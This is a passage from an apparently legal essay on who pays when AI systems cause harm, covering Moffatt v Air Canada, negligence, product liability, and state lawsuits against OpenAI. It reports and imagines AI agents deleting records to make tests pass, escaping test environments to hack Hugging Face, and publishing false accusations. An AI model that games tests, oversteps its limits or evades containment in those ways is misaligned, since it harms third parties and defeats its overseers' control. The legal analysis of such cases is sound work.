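The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's argument as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, though many accounts of the case attribute that claim to the airline itself. In the passage quoted in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary on the case, the tribunal introduces this interpretation with "In effect" and notes that the airline never explained why it thought it wasn't liable. It is hard to see what explanation would have worked. An airline is ordinarily responsible for what its employees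 tell customers, so the argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person.

The tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether that came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this required an untrue or misleading statement that Moffatt had relied on, as well as the usual elements of negligence. The tribunal found all of these. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline because, as *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, on Mondaq, explains, the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in total.

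The ruling has limited weight because it does not bind other courts, and the small-claims tribunal appears to have received no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. But a higher court would probably have reached the same result, because an airline that gives customers wrong information about its own fares ordinarily has to compensate them for their losses.

### What the rules have in common

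All of these rules depend on someone having written down what the system is supposed to do. A self-driving car has authorised locations and circumstances, and a medical device has an intended use and a change plan. Air Canada didn't write its bereavement policy as a limit on its chatbot, but the policy served just as well because anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with it.

The existing rules also identify whom an injured person can pursue, which is the authorised self-driving entity or an insurer for the car, the manufacturer for the medical device, and the airline for the chatbot. They also set standards for whether the system did well enough, such as comparison with a careful human driver for the car and a minimum sensitivity for the monitor.

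*Benavides* is the hardest of the examples and the one where much of this was missing. Tesla warned drivers to pay attention, but the car kept driving when McGee didn't. He and the company were each partly responsible, and no regulator had settled in advance how to divide that responsibility. The jury reached its verdict six years after the crash, and the parties are still arguing. Moffatt had an answer within about fifteen months of booking the flight. Some of that difference is due to the amounts at stake, $812 for Moffatt and $243 million in *Benavides*, because the larger sum pays for many more lawyers.

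### Opaque systems

The rules have weak points even when the task is fixed. For example, nobody may be able to explain why a trained model produced a particular answer. That matters less than people often think. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not examine how the chatbot worked, because the wrong answer was visible on the screen. The FDA asks for evidence of how often the monitor is right and doesn't require an explanation of each alarm.

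A company may know what its system did but not want to share the records, or the records may not explain the behaviour even to the company. The law has good remedies for the first problem, secrecy. Under the UK Act, the government can order a self-driving company to hand over information, even if the company must first put it into a new form, and to bring in its employees for questioning. A company that withholds the information or gives false answers commits an offence. An injured person doesn't have these powers, although regulations can also require companies to share data with insurers.

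When even the company can't explain a system's behaviour, testing is the best substitute available, but it measures only average performance. A patient monitor that catches 95% of emergencies may be an excellent product, but the family of a patient in the other 5% can't learn from that figure whether a better-designed monitor would have caught the emergency.

### Proving what caused the harm

The family's difficulty is proving causation. Suppose the old version of the monitor missed 5 emergencies in every 100, and the update misses 9, including the same 5. The old version would have caught four of the nine emergencies that the update misses. A civil court usually requires proof that something is more likely than not, and each of the nine families can show only a 44% chance that the update made the difference. All nine could lose, although the update caused four of the misses. If the drop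 in sensitivity was within the margin that the FDA had accepted, the families might also struggle to show that the monitor was defective.

Unlike most products, software can be tested again on the same data. If the manufacturer has kept the old version and the hospital has kept the patient's readings, an expert can run the old version on those readings and see whether the alarm sounds. The FDA already expects manufacturers to test each new version against the original and the most recent one. Its regulations also require them to keep records for the device's expected life or two years, whichever is longer. The test won't prove that a nurse would have arrived in time, but courts have long dealt with that kind of question.

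Another partial remedy is to let the jury divide fault, as in *Benavides*, so that it doesn't have to choose either the driver or the car as the only cause. It's hard to know how anyone could check a figure like 67%, but a rough division is better than leaving the injured person with nothing because two parties contributed. The EU's new product liability rules go further and let courts presume a causal link in some technically difficult cases.

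### Many contributors

If the diagnostic system in the earlier hospital example gets a diagnosis wrong, the patient can't easily find out which of its developers made the mistake.

Of all the problems with fixed tasks, this problem has the best remedy, which is to name a responsible company in advance. The UK Act does this for every authorised car. It also requires the company to be of good financial standing, which matters as much as the name, because a right to sue a company with no money is worth very little. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did something similar without any special law. It held the airline responsible for its chatbot, so Moffatt never had to find out who designed it, possibly an outside supplier.

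Naming one company doesn't settle who should ultimately bear the loss. If a supplier's faulty software causes a crash, the company on the register may want to recover what it paid, and it will need a contract or a second lawsuit to do so. That can be slow and expensive, but the dispute is between businesses, and the injured person doesn't have to wait for it to be resolved.

### Use outside the boundary

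A written limit is only useful if people stay within it. Under the UK Act, the user-in-charge loses her protection if the self-driving feature is running outside its authorised conditions because she tampered with the car, or because someone else did and she knew. This exception doesn't apply if she merely presses the button on the wrong road and the car starts to drive itself. The company therefore has a strong reason to build a car that won't switch into self-driving mode there.

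A warning is a weaker remedy because it works only if the person warned heeds it. Washington Legal Foundation stresses that McGee disregarded repeated warnings that Autopilot did not replace attentive driving. That is a fair point against McGee, but it is less convincing as a defence of the design, since drivers who trust a system that usually works are the ones who reach for their phones.

The FDA's change plans have a gap here too. They bar the manufacturer from releasing an unapproved version, but they don't physically stop a clinician from using the skin software on an untested kind of image. The labelling has to give adequate directions, and a harmed patient might sue the clinician or the hospital for negligence. A chatbot's use is even less limited, because customers can type whatever they like.

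In all these examples, a person goes beyond the limits set by the rules, so the law can threaten that person with a penalty or make them pay. The monitor that learned to predict instability comes closest to an exception, because nobody planned for it to have that ability. But the manufacturer still has to decide to release the new version before it can reach a patient, and the FDA can require a review first.

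## Is harm foreseeable when the system chose the harmful act?

Suppose one of the shops using the ordering system is a bakery. The maintenance agent deletes customer records to make its tests pass, including a note that one customer is allergic to nuts. She orders a cake, the baker sees no warning on the screen, and she ends up in hospital. Nobody at the software company told the agent to delete anything. Can the customer make the company pay?

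The bakery would rely on its contract with the software company to recover its own losses. Businesses in an AI supply chain generally divide the risk mainly by contract, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* The customer has no contract with the software company, so her best route is probably a negligence claim.

### Negligence, element by element

She has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

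Duty is fairly easy to prove under California law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries that their lack of ordinary care causes to others. English courts are more cautious in new situations. They ask whether harm to someone like the customer was foreseeable, whether she and the company were closely enough connected, and whether a duty would be fair. A company that gives bakers a box for recording allergies can foresee that someone may get hurt if the contents disappear. Her claim would be much harder to win if she had only lost money, because courts in both places restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

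The court has to judge breach by what the company knew or should have known before the deletion.

If the baker never looked at the screen, the missing note made no difference, and her claim fails the "but for" test of causation.

She must also have suffered damage, so a customer who spots the nuts in time has no claim. The company pays only for kinds of damage that were reasonably foreseeable. An allergic reaction qualifies, but if a burglar emptied her house while she was in hospital, the company would almost certainly not have to replace her jewellery.

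Foreseeability matters at three points, and the court needs more detail at some than at others. For duty, it need only be foreseeable that carelessness could hurt someone in the customer's position. For breach, the court needs a rough idea of how likely and how serious the harm was, because that determines which precautions were worth taking. To decide how far liability extends, the court compares the injury with the kind the company should have guarded against.

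### The kind of harm and how it happens

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole, where paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have expected an explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The defendant has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it will happen.

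This rule is harder to apply consistently than it sounds. Soon afterward, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal considered a factory accident in which a worker had knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but instead the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later, burning a man standing nearby. He lost his case. It is hard to see why the explosion in the earlier case counted as just another way of being burned by a lamp, while the eruption did not count as another way of being burned by a splash.

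Lawyers can make a harm seem more or less foreseeable by describing it more broadly or more narrowly. The customer's lawyer will say that the company should have foreseen the loss of customer records. The company's lawyer will reply that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would destroy records to make tests pass. The customer's lawyer has the better argument, because a backup would have restored the allergy note whether an agent, a tired engineer or a failing disk had destroyed it.

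Unlike a paraffin lamp, an agent in some sense chooses what it does. The law has already dealt with harm that people choose to do. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers had taken a group of young offenders to an island and gone to bed when they should have been supervising them. Some of the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the boys chose to do this, because the officers were there to prevent it. A company that puts an agent in a closed test environment has taken on a similar job. If anything, it has a weaker excuse than the Home Office, because the yacht's owner could at least have sued the boys, and an agent can't be sued.

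### Which precautions were worth taking?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it had broken loose and sunk. He suggested comparing three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

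B < P × L.

Suppose that having an engineer approve every change the agent makes to live data would cost the software company $50,000 a year, and that losing the data would cost those affected a total of $10 million. If the chance of losing it in a given year is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10,000, so the company can skip the approvals without being negligent. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000, so skipping them is a breach. The threshold is 0.5%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the approvals.

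These figures hold only if the approvals would prevent every loss. If a hurried engineer would catch only half of the bad changes, the approvals save $50,000 a year at a 1% risk, which only just covers their cost. P also has to cover the same period as B. An agent with a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the data on any one run has about a 1% chance of doing so over a year of 1,000 runs. A company that runs many agents therefore can't judge its risk by how rarely any single one misbehaves.

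Known incidents raise P, as two English cases about cricket show. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit a woman in the road outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls into that road about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found the club not negligent. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls reached the neighbouring houses several times a season, and the club lost. The game was equally valuable in both cases, but the second club had far more reason to expect damage.

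The same thing can happen to the software company. It might put the risk at 0.1% only because nothing has gone wrong so far. Then it reads that agents destroyed live data at 4 of 400 similar businesses last year, which is 1%. Its own agent hasn't changed, but a reasonable company would now pay for the approvals. Not having read the report would be a weak defense, because the court asks what the company should have known. The court wouldn't count an incident that became public only after the deletion.

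Real cases won't have figures this neat. English courts weigh the same considerations without algebra, and American juries don't usually get numbers for P either. The formula is still useful because it makes people specify the precaution they have in mind and what it would have cost.

### The UK statement on AI harms

Lavy and colleagues applied English law to these questions in their statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", a definition that A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* calls "deceptively simple". Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafting, explains that autonomy here covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and a user's limited control over the output.

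Harm from an AI system can be foreseeable even if AI is unpredictable by definition, though a company might argue otherwise. A stable owner can foresee that a nervous horse may kick somebody without being able to predict which afternoon it will happen. Knowing that the horse is unpredictable is a reason to keep children away from it.

The statement's conclusion is consistent with this. In Whittaker's summary, developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm their AI causes when it acts autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. They are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous. So a company is more likely to be liable if its agent attacks someone unprompted than if a criminal tells the agent to do it. Courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrongdoing, but when an agent acts unprompted, the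 only people who could be held liable are those who built and deployed it.

General-purpose models complicate this. Whittaker writes that a developer whose application has a narrow purpose is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a foundation model (a large general model on which others build products) is mostly unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. If a clinic turns a general chatbot into a tool for choosing drug doses without testing it properly, the chatbot's developer can say it had no way of knowing. This protection would not have helped OpenAI much in an English court over Hugging Face, because OpenAI built the models, set them to work and wrote the instructions for its own hacking exercise. A&O Shearman also notes that developers could face liability for creating a "source of danger", a description that fits a hacking agent.

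Matthew Lavy, the lead drafter, thinks it is usually obvious where liability falls. He told the Law Gazette that in practice someone has decided to use AI for a purpose, and that in most real examples this use, or a decision not to use AI, causes the harm. He's probably right about most cases, but under an open mandate the human decision may have been only to switch the agent on months before.

The statement's conclusions are most tentative on causation. Whittaker lists opaque decision-making among the most difficult challenges, although English law has ways around the "but for" test. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos at several employers and could not prove whose fibres had given them cancer. The House of Lords let them recover damages from employers who had materially increased the risk. Courts may also ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage.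 According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version expanded on this point, among others, after a public consultation.

Causation is even harder to prove when an agent looks for workarounds. Suppose that the software company carelessly gave its agent a password for the live database. The company can argue that the agent would have found another way in without it. Experts could test this by rerunning the task many times. If the agent deletes records in 60 runs out of 100 with the password and in 15 without it, withholding the password would have prevented about 45 of every 60 deletions, or 75%. That is enough for a court that asks whether the carelessness more likely than not caused the deletion. If the agent still deletes records in 40 runs without the password, the figure falls to 33% and the customer loses under the ordinary test, even though the company's carelessness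 raised the chance of deletion from 40% to 60%. She would then need an exception like the one in *Fairchild*, which courts have limited to a small group of cases.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has been in force since January 2026 and is set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

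The section is narrow. Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability or whether somebody else was partly at fault. Late amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified the section's effect on defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If the bakery's customer sued in California, the software company could not argue that it wasn't responsible because the agent did it. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion, that the baker would have missed the warning anyway, or that the bakery had ignored advice to keep its own copy of the records. The customer would still have to prove negligence.

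The line between the forbidden argument and the permitted ones isn't entirely clear. A company might argue that the agent's behaviour was so extraordinary that it broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the injury. That sounds like blaming the AI, but it is also an argument about causation and foreseeability. A court would probably admit evidence that the behaviour was extraordinary but reject the agent's independence as an excuse in itself. The section mainly keeps the dispute on what the company should have expected.

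### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His office argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the attack, and he notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

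OpenAI's own account of the break-in includes the warning signs that one of its teams noticed in late May, so those are not in dispute. The claims that OpenAI was careless or deceived the public about its testing are so far only allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports another claim from the complaint, that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. For foreseeability, it matters how many of them came before July and how many tests OpenAI ran in total. An incident in June, when an agent allegedly got non-public data from Australian government websites, would count, but anything that came to light in September would not.

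California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It doesn't claim negligence, so the court could decide the whole case without saying whether OpenAI was negligent. But a ruling on nuisance would probably still influence negligence cases, because Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to the comparison that Hand made.

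California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one violation, each of the two named OpenAI entities would owe $1.75 million, though this is only a guess at how a court might count. OpenAI would hardly notice that amount and would care more about the orders Bonta is seeking, including one to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also have to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

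Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. He did not argue that the AI had acted alone. OpenAI had come closer to that argument in August, when it wrote that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Section 1714.46 would stop OpenAI from using that argument as a defence in a private lawsuit, but it less clearly applies to a suit by the state, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff". No court has yet ruled on any of California's claims.

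On June 1, 2026, before the break-in, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. One of its main examples is a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Police say the accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where on campus to attack. In a response to a victim's family, quoted in WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said ChatGPT gave factual information available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal.

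If the allegations are true, a person used the system to do harm. An English court following the UK statement would treat the shooting as misuse and ask whether ChatGPT was obviously dangerous. Florida's courts will apply their own law, but the difference between a person's misuse and a system's own choice matters there too, because the shooting is little evidence of whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to hack someone.

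On September 28 Uthmeier added the hacking to the case. He asked the court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. He argues that the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). The motion, quoted in the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), cites the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other reported hacks and attempts, all "without the Defendants' knowledge". The same article covers a separate suit that a non-profit called LASST brought over the break-in.

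If OpenAI really didn't know about those incidents, they can't show that it foresaw the attack in July, though they may show that it monitored its agents badly. The incidents are better evidence for an injunction, which concerns what might happen next. By September, anyone estimating the chance of another break-in had much more information than OpenAI had on July 7.

A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. No court appears to have ruled on the injunction or OpenAI's liability. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT is responsible for the shooting and says it wants to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

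### Does negligence turn into strict liability?

Everyone who works with AI now knows that an agent may do something harmful. If knowing this is enough to make harm foreseeable, then all harm from agents is foreseeable, and a company seems to be liable whenever its agent hurts someone. That would in effect impose strict liability without a vote by any legislature.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because negligence requires both foreseeable harm and a failure to take a reasonable precaution. In the Hand example, the company could foresee a 0.1% chance of losing its data but wasn't negligent. Even strict liability, which differs from negligence in that taking care is no defence, often requires that the harm be foreseeable. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), the American rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, covers foreseeable harms "even when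 reasonable care is exercised".

The worry is still reasonable, because a jury judging in hindsight can find a breach where the law wouldn't. After an accident, it is easy to think of a precaution that would have worked. If the risk is only that an agent may do something harmful, the one precaution sure to work is not running the agent, so a jury that reasons this way will find a breach every time.

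A risk is best described in enough detail for a company to identify a particular precaution. If the risk is that "an agent may alter data to make a test pass," the company can give the agent a copy of the data. If the risk is that "a hacking agent may get out of its test environment," the company can improve the isolation and have someone watch the network. A court shouldn't accept "an agent may do something harmful" as the risk that the company ignored, because that description is too general to identify a precaution.

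California's allegation about Hugging Face passes this test. Bonta names the models, the weak environment and the lack of oversight. In OpenAI's favour, much of what happened was strange. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that it "felt very weird and unprecedented", and hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a hidden message board to understand a scoring program. But under *Hughes* the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. Here the harm was unauthorised access to another company's computers by a system that OpenAI was testing for its ability to break into computers. It is hard to think of a more foreseeable result of failing to contain such a system.

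In a negligence case, OpenAI would do better to contest breach. A claimant could argue that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software would have taken little effort, and that they made such attacks far rarer in OpenAI's later tests. OpenAI could reply that instructions to hold back would defeat the purpose of testing how well a model can hack. Tighter isolation is the more relevant precaution because it leaves the model free to attack the practice target. A court would need to know how burdensome that isolation would have been, and what the people in charge should have done about the warning signs in May.

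OpenAI's remark that every major lab has the same problem could help either side. It suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, and courts take industry practice seriously, but it also means the whole industry knew about the risk. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the tugs had no working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although most other tugs didn't carry radios either.

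An article in Noema, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, raises the opposite concern. It argues that AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the injury. If a company did all the standard testing and someone then got around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the company would probably not have to pay, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this view is a little too pessimistic. For new kinds of agent, though, it is more realistic than the fear of strict liability, because a victim can lose when nobody has yet invented a precaution that works, even if everyone clearly foresaw the harm.

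### The four versions of the maintenance agent

Suppose the nightly tests in (a) overload the database and the shops lose their overnight orders. Any engineer could foresee that and prevent it by running the tests on a separate machine. It makes no difference that an AI agent started them.

In (b), the agent's new code charges a shop twice. The company couldn't have known which line would be wrong, but bad code is an ordinary risk in software, and the usual precaution is to have someone review changes before release. The company was probably careless if it skipped the review, but probably not if a competent reviewer looked at the code and missed the mistake.

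The deletion in (c) put the bakery's customer in hospital. A few years ago the company could have argued, with some justification, that nobody expected software to destroy data to pass a test. That would be hard to argue after the incidents of 2026, and the defence may have been weak even before then, because companies already back up their data in case human engineers delete it by accident, and restoring a backup is a small burden compared with an allergic reaction. The customer's claim looks strong if the company had no backup, but is much weaker if it had one and the agent found a way to destroy that too.

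The open mandate in (d) is the hardest to judge. If the agent raises its prices and a shop loses money, the shop's claim would be mainly in contract, but the company could hardly call the price rise unforeseeable after telling the agent to improve the product as it saw fit. Foreseeability is harder to judge when the act is further from anything the company had in mind. For example, the agent might decide that the product would sell better if people thought less of a competitor, and publish false accusations against the competitor's founder. Before February 2026 that might have seemed fanciful. Since MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, a company that lets an agent post online without review has had a well-known example of what can happen.

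A wide mandate makes more kinds of harm possible and gives the company less reason to expect any particular one. That should not excuse the company, because it chose how wide to make the mandate. It could have required approval for prices and public posts and left the agent free to do everything else. The injured person will probably lose a negligence claim if nobody could have predicted the harm and no approval rule would have seemed worthwhile in that area.

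## What happens to rules built on a product's intended purpose?

The bakery's customer could also sue under product liability law, which makes a company pay for injuries caused by its defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. She would have to show that the product was defective, which courts judge partly by how people could be expected to use it. The EU's AI Act relies more heavily on expected use, because many of its duties depend on what the company behind a system says the system is for. Both laws could be hard to apply to an agent that finds its own work.

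### Two tests for a defect

American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one item differ from its design, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect affects every item, and a warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction.

A court would more likely treat the deletion of the customer's allergy note as a design defect than as a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the agent has the same tendency. A manufacturing defect would be easier for her to prove, since she would only have to compare the agent with its design, and nobody designed it to destroy data. There are two main tests for a design defect.

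Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Shopkeepers don't expect maintenance software to erase allergy notes, so the agent is defective under this test. The test is less useful for an agent with an open mandate, because ordinary people have little idea what to expect from one. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that juries should not use the test where everyday experience doesn't tell people how safely a product should perform. Expectations can also fall if news reports of agents destroying data become common. A shopkeeper may come to expect such losses, and on a literal reading of the test the agent is no longer defective.

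The *risk-utility test* compares a design's risks with its benefits, usually by considering whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. Suppose a developer sells the maintenance agent to 10,000 businesses, and each year three of them each lose data worth $200,000. Making the agent ask permission before deleting anything would have prevented all three losses. If the interruptions cost each business $20 a year, the change costs a total of $200,000 and prevents $600,000 in losses, so the original design is defective. If they cost each business $100, the change costs $1 million, so the original design passes.

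This is close to Learned Hand's comparison, except that the jury judges the product instead of the people who made it. The alternative reduces the product's usefulness more when the mandate is open, because every request for permission takes away some of the freedom the buyer paid for.

States differ on which test to use. Florida's Supreme Court endorsed the consumer expectations test in 2015. In California a plaintiff can use either test. Once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

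### Is an AI system a product in the United States?

Both tests apply only if the court accepts that the AI system is a product. American courts developed this law for physical things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. The federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known case to raise the question for AI. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life in February 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The case was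 at an early stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling.

Conway's distinction could help people harmed by agents. Deleting a record or breaking into a server doesn't express an idea, so product liability should apply more easily to those acts than to a conversation.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law. It fits agents unusually well because it covers systems that pursue objectives defined by a machine as well as by a human. Its definition of a design also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a system's departure from its intended purpose had nothing to do with the design.

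The claimant would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the system's design was "manifestly unreasonable". A developer would gain little by not stating what its system was for, because the court would infer an intended use from the market it targeted and how it distributed the system.

The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, so it might help someone like Scott Shambaugh, whom an AI agent attacked in a blog post. The bill's findings mention harm to businesses, but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, which leaves out companies such as Hugging Face. A claim for defective design also depends on what the product was like "at the time of sale or distribution", which is hard to apply to a model that its developer only used internally.

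The bill has made little progress. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk, but in June wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy, and the law firm Leake & Andersson writes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that it is unclear whether his administration would support the bill.

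### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, treats software as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that companies release from that date, and the old law still covers earlier ones.

Not every EU country will be ready. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, while five countries had made no known public progress. Germany published its law in October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The UK, which is outside the EU, may adopt a similar rule. In October 2026 the Law Commission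 proposed treating software and AI as products, though The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that its final report is not due until late 2027.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's own machine or in the cloud. Its recitals add that a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive does not treat information as a product, much as in the mushroom case. It also excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. That may exempt some of the programs hobbyists use to run agents, but it does not exempt a company that builds such a program into something it sells.

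A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, considering how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but the word "entitled" avoids one of that test's problems, because people who have read about rogue agents may expect to lose their data and still be entitled to better safety. An unsafe product is defective even if it carries a warning.

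The most important sentence for agents is in the recitals, where the European Parliament and Council write that a manufacturer whose product has "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recitals guide courts but aren't binding. Still, this one makes it hard for a manufacturer to defend itself by arguing that it never intended the agent to do what it did.

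#### Continuing control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. A carmaker, for example, isn't liable for brakes that a garage later damaged. The manufacturer can't use this defence when the defect comes from software, including machine-learning algorithms, that it still controls, and a company that can send updates generally controls the software. Most commercial agents get frequent updates, so their makers will seldom be able to use this defence.

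The law treats an agent as a new product if learning changes its original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The agent then counts as released on the day it changed, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims. For the same reason, an agent sold in November 2026 that learned to do riskier work in 2027 would probably come under the new rules.

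The manufacturer has another defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company's own engineers knew. The relevant period includes the time the product is within the maker's control, so a tendency that nobody could have found at release may become discoverable while the maker is still updating the agent. After the incidents of 2026, a developer will find it hard to argue that nobody knew agents could go beyond their assigned tasks. Countries may restrict this defence, and Finland excludes it.

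#### Presumptions of defect and causation

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive gives her several kinds of help:

1. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
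3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

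The last one may not help the nine families in the patient-monitor example, each of whom could show a 44% chance that the update had made the difference. The Directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. The recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand, so it must mean something less. A court that took it to mean more likely than not would still reject all nine families' claims.

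Germany's new law goes further on disclosure than the Directive requires. Courts can also order evidence from suppliers and service providers that aren't being sued, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A person injured by an agent could sue the company whose name is on it and ask the court for the model developer's records too, although companies that aren't being sued may refuse to reveal trade secrets.

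### Who can claim, and for what?

Only human beings can claim under the Directive for damage they suffer themselves. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for work. They can also recover the cost of restoring destroyed data, unless they used the data for any professional purpose.

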